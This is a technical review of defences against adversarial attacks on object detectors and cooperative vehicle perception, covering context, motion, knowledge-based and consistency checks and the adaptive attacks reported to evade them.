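A stop sign usually stands at a junction, near a stop line or a street name, and a speed limit sign rarely does. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses such regularities to build a check for Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each one. An added network connects every region with all the others and with the image as a whole. For each region, it records a context profile, which consists of the region's visual features and numbers that describe how the other regions influenced them.

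For each class, an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress data and rebuild them) is trained on the profiles of unattacked detections. The system then passes the profile of each new detection to the autoencoder for the reported class. An autoencoder trained on speed limit signs should rebuild the profile of a stop sign badly, so the system flags the region as attacked if the reconstruction error is large.

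Li and colleagues measured the check by its AUC, the probability that a random attacked region gets a larger error than a random clean one; guessing gives 0.5. When an attack altered the pixels of one object to change its class, the AUC was 0.938 on Pascal VOC and 0.959 on COCO, a larger set of everyday photographs. Most of this came from the region's own features. Without the numbers describing the other regions, the AUC was still 0.866 and 0.901, whereas a simple check of which classes tend to occur together scored only 0.675 and 0.605. A region's features also reflect some of its surroundings, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the object from its context. But it suggests that the check relies largely on the same clue as the filter in abductive fusion, a mismatch between an object's features and its label.

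Context helped most when false alarms had to be rare. In a test with 1,000 altered stop signs, all of which the detector misclassified, the full check caught 54% at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of clean regions. Without context it caught 33%. At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean regions, it caught 93% with context and 91% without. These false-alarm rates are per region, so in video with 100 clean regions per frame, a rate of 0.1% produces one false flag every ten frames on average.

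A context check can also flag the wrong object. In one photograph, relabelling a horse changed the context of a person so much that the system flagged the person as well, although Li and colleagues found this was rare.

This check needs access to the internals of one particular detector. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) removed that requirement in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* by using only class labels and rough positions. They write the detected objects as a sentence, hide one word at a time, and have a language model trained on such sentences predict the missing word. If the predictions fit the reported objects poorly, the system flags the image. The AUC was above 0.72 in most tests, slightly worse than the earlier check, but the method works with any detector, and an engineer could run it on the merged output of an ensemble. It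 needs several objects per image, and a Pascal VOC photograph contains only 2.3 on average.

In *ADC*, several of the same researchers then tested an attacker who knows about the 2020 check. They set the threshold so that the check flagged 10% of clean Pascal VOC images. It caught 80% of ordinary attacks that gave an object the wrong class, but only 9.5% when the attacker also tried to keep the scene consistent. That is no more than its false-alarm rate, so a flag was no longer evidence of an attack. On COCO, detection fell from 88% to 16%. Keeping the details of the check secret did not help, because an attacker who trained a substitute on other images got past the real check just as often.

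*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) describes attacks that change the labels of several objects together, so that the false labels form a combination found in ordinary scenes. A check based only on which objects usually appear together would accept a person, a boat and water, even if the camera is pointing at a street. The attacker doesn't need to test these attacks on the target system first.

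A coordinated label flip often wouldn't need to go that far. All four classes in MDS-A belong in a city, so a check of which classes occur together is unlikely to flag a vehicle relabelled as "construction".

### Fit with movement over time

PercepGuard, a system by Man and colleagues, checks whether an object's label matches its movement. According to *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), the system infers the class from the sequence of bounding boxes alone, using a recurrent neural network, which processes the boxes one step at a time. If the boxes behave like a car's but the detector reports a pedestrian, the system raises an alarm.

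*Fight Fire with Fire* tested PercepGuard on 147 driving sequences in which an attack turned cars into pedestrians. PercepGuard had an F1 of 0.781, compared with 0.812 to 0.834 for the paper's own defence. These scores are rough estimates, since the test was small and run by researchers with a competing method.

Movement can also expose objects that do not exist. An attacker can send false signals to a LiDAR sensor to create a phantom car, but the phantom must move like a real car to avoid detection. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports a prototype that runs 41 times per second and detected phantom cars with a 98% success rate and 91% recall. The paper leaves smaller objects for future work.

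An attacker can avoid such checks by making smaller changes. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts boxes slightly, so that a vehicle mispredicts where another road user is going. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The attack did not aim to change the class, so this result does not show that PercepGuard would miss a flipped label. Label flips are harder to detect from motion when the two classes move alike, so a truck relabelled "bus" is harder to catch than one relabelled "pedestrian".

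Ordinary tracking also makes attacks harder, even without a special check. A tracker links detections from successive frames and tolerates brief errors. *ControlLoc* (2024) reports that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate of at least 98% over 60 consecutive frames, which allows about one failure. An attack that worked in 90% of frames, independently in each frame, would meet this requirement only 1.4% of the time. Failures in neighbouring frames are probably correlated, so the real chance could be considerably higher. The tracker can also be attacked, and *ControlLoc* presents an attack on the detector and tracker together.

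A newer design, *AD²* (2026), checks for inconsistencies over time and between cameras. It uses a classifier trained on images from left, centre and right cameras with overlapping fields of view, so a false object in the overlap has to look right from two positions and in successive frames.

### Stated knowledge and auxiliary models

Engineers can also state regularities directly instead of leaving a network to learn them. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel et al., 2021) combines a main traffic-sign classifier with auxiliary models through stated relations between their outputs, such as the fact that a stop sign is octagonal and a speed limit sign is not. If the main model outputs "speed limit" but a shape model detects an octagon, the relation favours "stop", whereas the rule in abductive fusion does not indicate which label to favour.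 If the shape model is right 90% of the time for both signs, its output multiplies the odds of "stop" against "speed limit" by nine.

In one series of tests, the attackers had no access to the models' internals and used kinds of attack the pipeline had not been prepared for. The added knowledge raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points across ten attack settings and lowered it by about one point on unattacked images. Accuracy under attack was still only 52% to 85%, compared with 98% without an attack. For a classifier already trained on altered images, the gain was 3 to 12 points. The auxiliary models help only if the attack doesn't mislead them in a matching way.

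Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, use a simpler relation. An object detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel, should find the same things. If the two models report N₁ and N₂ objects, and m of these match in both place and class, their consistency score is

C = 2m / (N₁ + N₂)

This score is F1 with the second model's output in place of the marked objects, so the system can compute it while driving. If the score falls below a threshold, the system treats the image as attacked.

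Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images. When an attack targeted one model in a pair, every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and the best pairs reached 0.999. Unexpectedly, pairs with similar architectures did best. An attack on one model also disrupted the other, but the two then detected different false objects. The usual advice for voting is the opposite, to choose detectors that an attack is unlikely to affect together. Similar models may be useful for detecting an attack even if they are bad at recovering the right answer.

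They also tested an attacker who tries to fool both models and make their false outputs agree. The table shows the result for one pair, with mAP as a percentage.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
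| On both, seeking agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Even when the attacker gave agreement the most weight, the AUC was 0.95. This is much better than the scene check did in *ADC*, but Chen and colleagues attacked their own defence and acknowledge that the attack could be improved. An outside team with a better way of producing agreement might lower the AUC.

The attack also disturbed many objects, which makes it easier to detect with a score for the whole image. Suppose both models find the same 20 objects, and an attacker flips the label of one object in one model. Nineteen matches remain, so the score is 38/40, or 0.95, which is above the average for clean images. If the attacker flips the label to the same wrong class in both models, all 20 objects match and the score is 1.

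### Vehicles that share their detections

The same weakness matters when vehicles share detections to see around corners or past obstructions. In late fusion, each vehicle sends the objects it has detected. In intermediate fusion, it sends features computed from its sensor data, and the receiver turns them into detections. Either way, the receiver cannot directly verify what another vehicle reports, and a compromised vehicle could hide one oncoming car while reporting everything else correctly.

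Existing defences measure agreement in different ways. ROBOSAC merges the data of randomly chosen groups of vehicles and rejects groups whose detections differ too much from the receiver's own. LUCIA looks for senders whose features differ from the rest. MATE keeps a trust score for each vehicle, which rises when the vehicle's reports agree with the combined picture and falls when they do not.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, argue that a single score per vehicle allows true reports to hide a false one. In a simplified example, a vehicle correctly reports 29 objects in every frame and invents one. After ten frames it has made 290 true reports and ten false ones. A trust score that starts with one imaginary report of each kind would then be 291/302, or 0.96. A separate score for the invented object would be 1/12, or 0.08. Watching for longer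 does not lower the single score, because the vehicle still makes 29 true reports for every false one.

Their system, SABER, therefore adds a separate trust score for suspicious combinations of vehicle and object. It works in four steps:

1. It estimates each vehicle's general reliability with MATE's method.
2. For each object near at least one vehicle, it keeps a running total of suspicious reports and omissions. Suppose honest vehicles miss such an object in 10% of frames and the system is looking for a rate of 50%. Each omission then adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.6 to the total, and each correct report subtracts 0.6, down to a minimum of zero. Only a persistent problem reaches the threshold for closer examination.
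3. It compares the suspicious reports with what the other vehicles say, giving more weight to a contradiction when their evidence is strong. The vehicle under examination has no influence on this reference.
4. It limits the vehicle's overall trust to the lowest score for any object under examination.

SABER also addresses a problem that the voting rules leave open, namely what a missing box means. An omission counts against an object only if the vehicle has declared that the object's location is in view. (A dishonest vehicle can make false declarations about this too.)

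Liu and colleagues tested the defences on OPV2V, a simulated dataset, in scenes with three to five vehicles. One vehicle shared unaltered data for ten frames and then falsified data about a single object for ten more. For intermediate fusion, they used an established attack that falsifies the features near one object. Each entry in the table gives the share of attackers caught, followed by the share of honest vehicles wrongly flagged.

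| Defence | Late fusion, object hidden | Late fusion, object invented | Intermediate fusion, object hidden | Intermediate fusion, object invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | – | – | 3.9% / 3.5% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| LUCIA | – | – | 30.0% / 27.7% | 27.1% / 27.4% |
| MATE | 97.2% / 14.5% | 11.4% / 10.1% | 94.7% / 26.0% | 34.3% / 20.7% |
| SABER | 90.3% / 3.5% | 100% / 5.6% | 85.9% / 1.3% | 87.6% / 1.4% |

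ROBOSAC flagged attackers hardly more often than honest vehicles. It compares whole sets of detections, so one false object leaves the agreement high enough to pass. Even when attackers invented three objects, it caught only 1.9% of them. A stricter threshold would also reject more honest vehicles.

SABER was not best in every test. MATE caught more vehicles that hid objects, but it also made many more false accusations. LUCIA did better against another attack, which hides an object by changing the whole feature map, with an AUC of 0.993 compared with 0.965 for SABER. SABER's clearest advantage is in detecting invented objects. In late fusion, its AUC for these was 0.958, compared with 0.531 for MATE. Quadrupling MATE's penalties raised its detection rate only to 35.6% and increased the share of honest vehicles it flagged to 32.0%.

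Excluding a vehicle from its own reference was essential. When Liu and colleagues included it, detection in late fusion fell from 90.3% to 5.5% for hidden objects and from 100% to zero for invented ones. Part of the drop came from keeping the same trust threshold, but even with the threshold adjusted to catch at least 90% of attackers, this version flagged more honest vehicles than the full system did. Checking each detector in an ensemble against the majority vote has a similar problem, because the detector's own vote counts toward the majority.

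The experiment had only one liar per scene. With three vehicles, two liars could report the same phantom car, making the honest vehicle the one that disagrees. This is the collusion problem from voting theory, and excluding one vehicle at a time does not solve it. Liu and colleagues also give no guarantee against attacks that last one or two frames or keep switching to new objects. If only one honest vehicle can see the disputed location, the system may be unable to tell which of two conflicting reports is true. Liu and colleagues tested hidden and invented objects but not false class labels, so the detection rates do not directly apply to coordinated label flips.

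### Agreement about identity that ignores movement

Sensor networks that follow moving objects also have to agree on which object is which. Here a label is an object's identity, such as "target 7", not its class. *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2026) examines networks in which sensors share tracks, the estimated paths of objects over time. Two sensors treat their tracks as the same object if the average distance between the tracks is below a cutoff c.

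The distance between two tracks at each moment is capped at c, so their average distance falls below c if they are closer than c at even one moment. Two tracks can therefore match even if they are far apart the rest of the time. The rule does not test whether an object could have moved along a given track.

Calatrava and colleagues simulated three sensors, two targets and an attacker who controlled the middle sensor's communications. By sending a false track, the attacker transferred the first target's identity to the second, so the network followed the second target as if it were the first. This worked even when the false track made an impossible jump. A check on speed and acceleration could have caught the jump, but the attack also worked with a smooth path designed to pass such a check.

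The study illustrates both thefts with a single run and uses 100 runs to measure the effect on tracking accuracy, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. The attack also depends on the first target passing through an area that no honest sensor can see, and on the sensors not knowing each other's fields of view. A sensor that knew the sender's field of view could at least check whether the sender could have observed the track it reported.

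### How much each constraint costs the attacker

Defenders can reply that even a beatable check helps, because every added constraint limits what the attacker can do. *ADC* provides some evidence for this. The table gives the share of all attempts on Pascal VOC that both fooled the detector and passed the scene check, calculated from the published rates.

| Aim of the attack | Attacker ignores the check | Attacker evades it, altering the whole image | Attacker evades it, altering only the target's area |
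|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 19% | 80% | 59% |
| Hidden object | 30% | 86% | 79% |
| Invented object | 39% | 66% | 33% |

Attackers gain far more from knowing about the check than they lose because of it. But an attacker who can alter only one part of the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, loses some of that gain, and all of it when trying to make the detector report an object that isn't there. In the COCO images, attacks also tended to succeed less often as the number of objects rose, probably because more objects had to fit the false scene.

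Adding checks works best if an attacker can't satisfy them all with the same change. If three independent checks each let 20% of attacks through, fewer than 1% pass all three. If the attacker adapts until each check lets 90% through, 73% pass all three. If each check also wrongly flags 10% of clean images, the three together wrongly flag 27%. An engineer needs to measure each check against an attacker who knows about all of them, or the extra checks may mainly add false alarms.

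Constraints also limit which false labels an attacker can use. For a truck on a motorway, a scene check makes "boat" suspicious and a motion check rules out "pedestrian". "Bus" passes both, but confusing a truck with a bus may make little difference to how a car should drive. These checks work less well for traffic signs. Speed limit signs for 20 and 70 have the same shape, stand in similar places and do not move, so general checks on scene, motion and shape would all miss the swap. A map of local speed limits could expose it, unless the attacker can also alter the map.

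### Evidence from systems in use

None of these studies documents a coordinated attack on an ensemble of detectors in everyday use. The evidence comes from stored images, simulations and a few physical tests. Liu and colleagues state that they used no real vehicles, and the collision they show took place in a simulator. Chen and colleagues tested a physical patch that stops a detector from recognizing traffic signs, and report that their check caught it in real time. *ControlLoc* cites earlier work in which physical attacks fooled object detectors, and the AdROD researchers used recordings from an independently organized vehicle test. These tests concern attacks on what a vehicle's own sensors pick up, and do not show how hard it would be, on a road, to make several separately built detectors report the same chosen label.

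A lack of documented cases is also weak evidence that no attack has happened. If a vehicle stores only the merged result, a successful coordinated flip looks like an ordinary misclassification. Investigators would need each detector's output, preferably with the original images, to see that several had switched to the same wrong label at once. Even then, they would have to rule out an accidental shared error.
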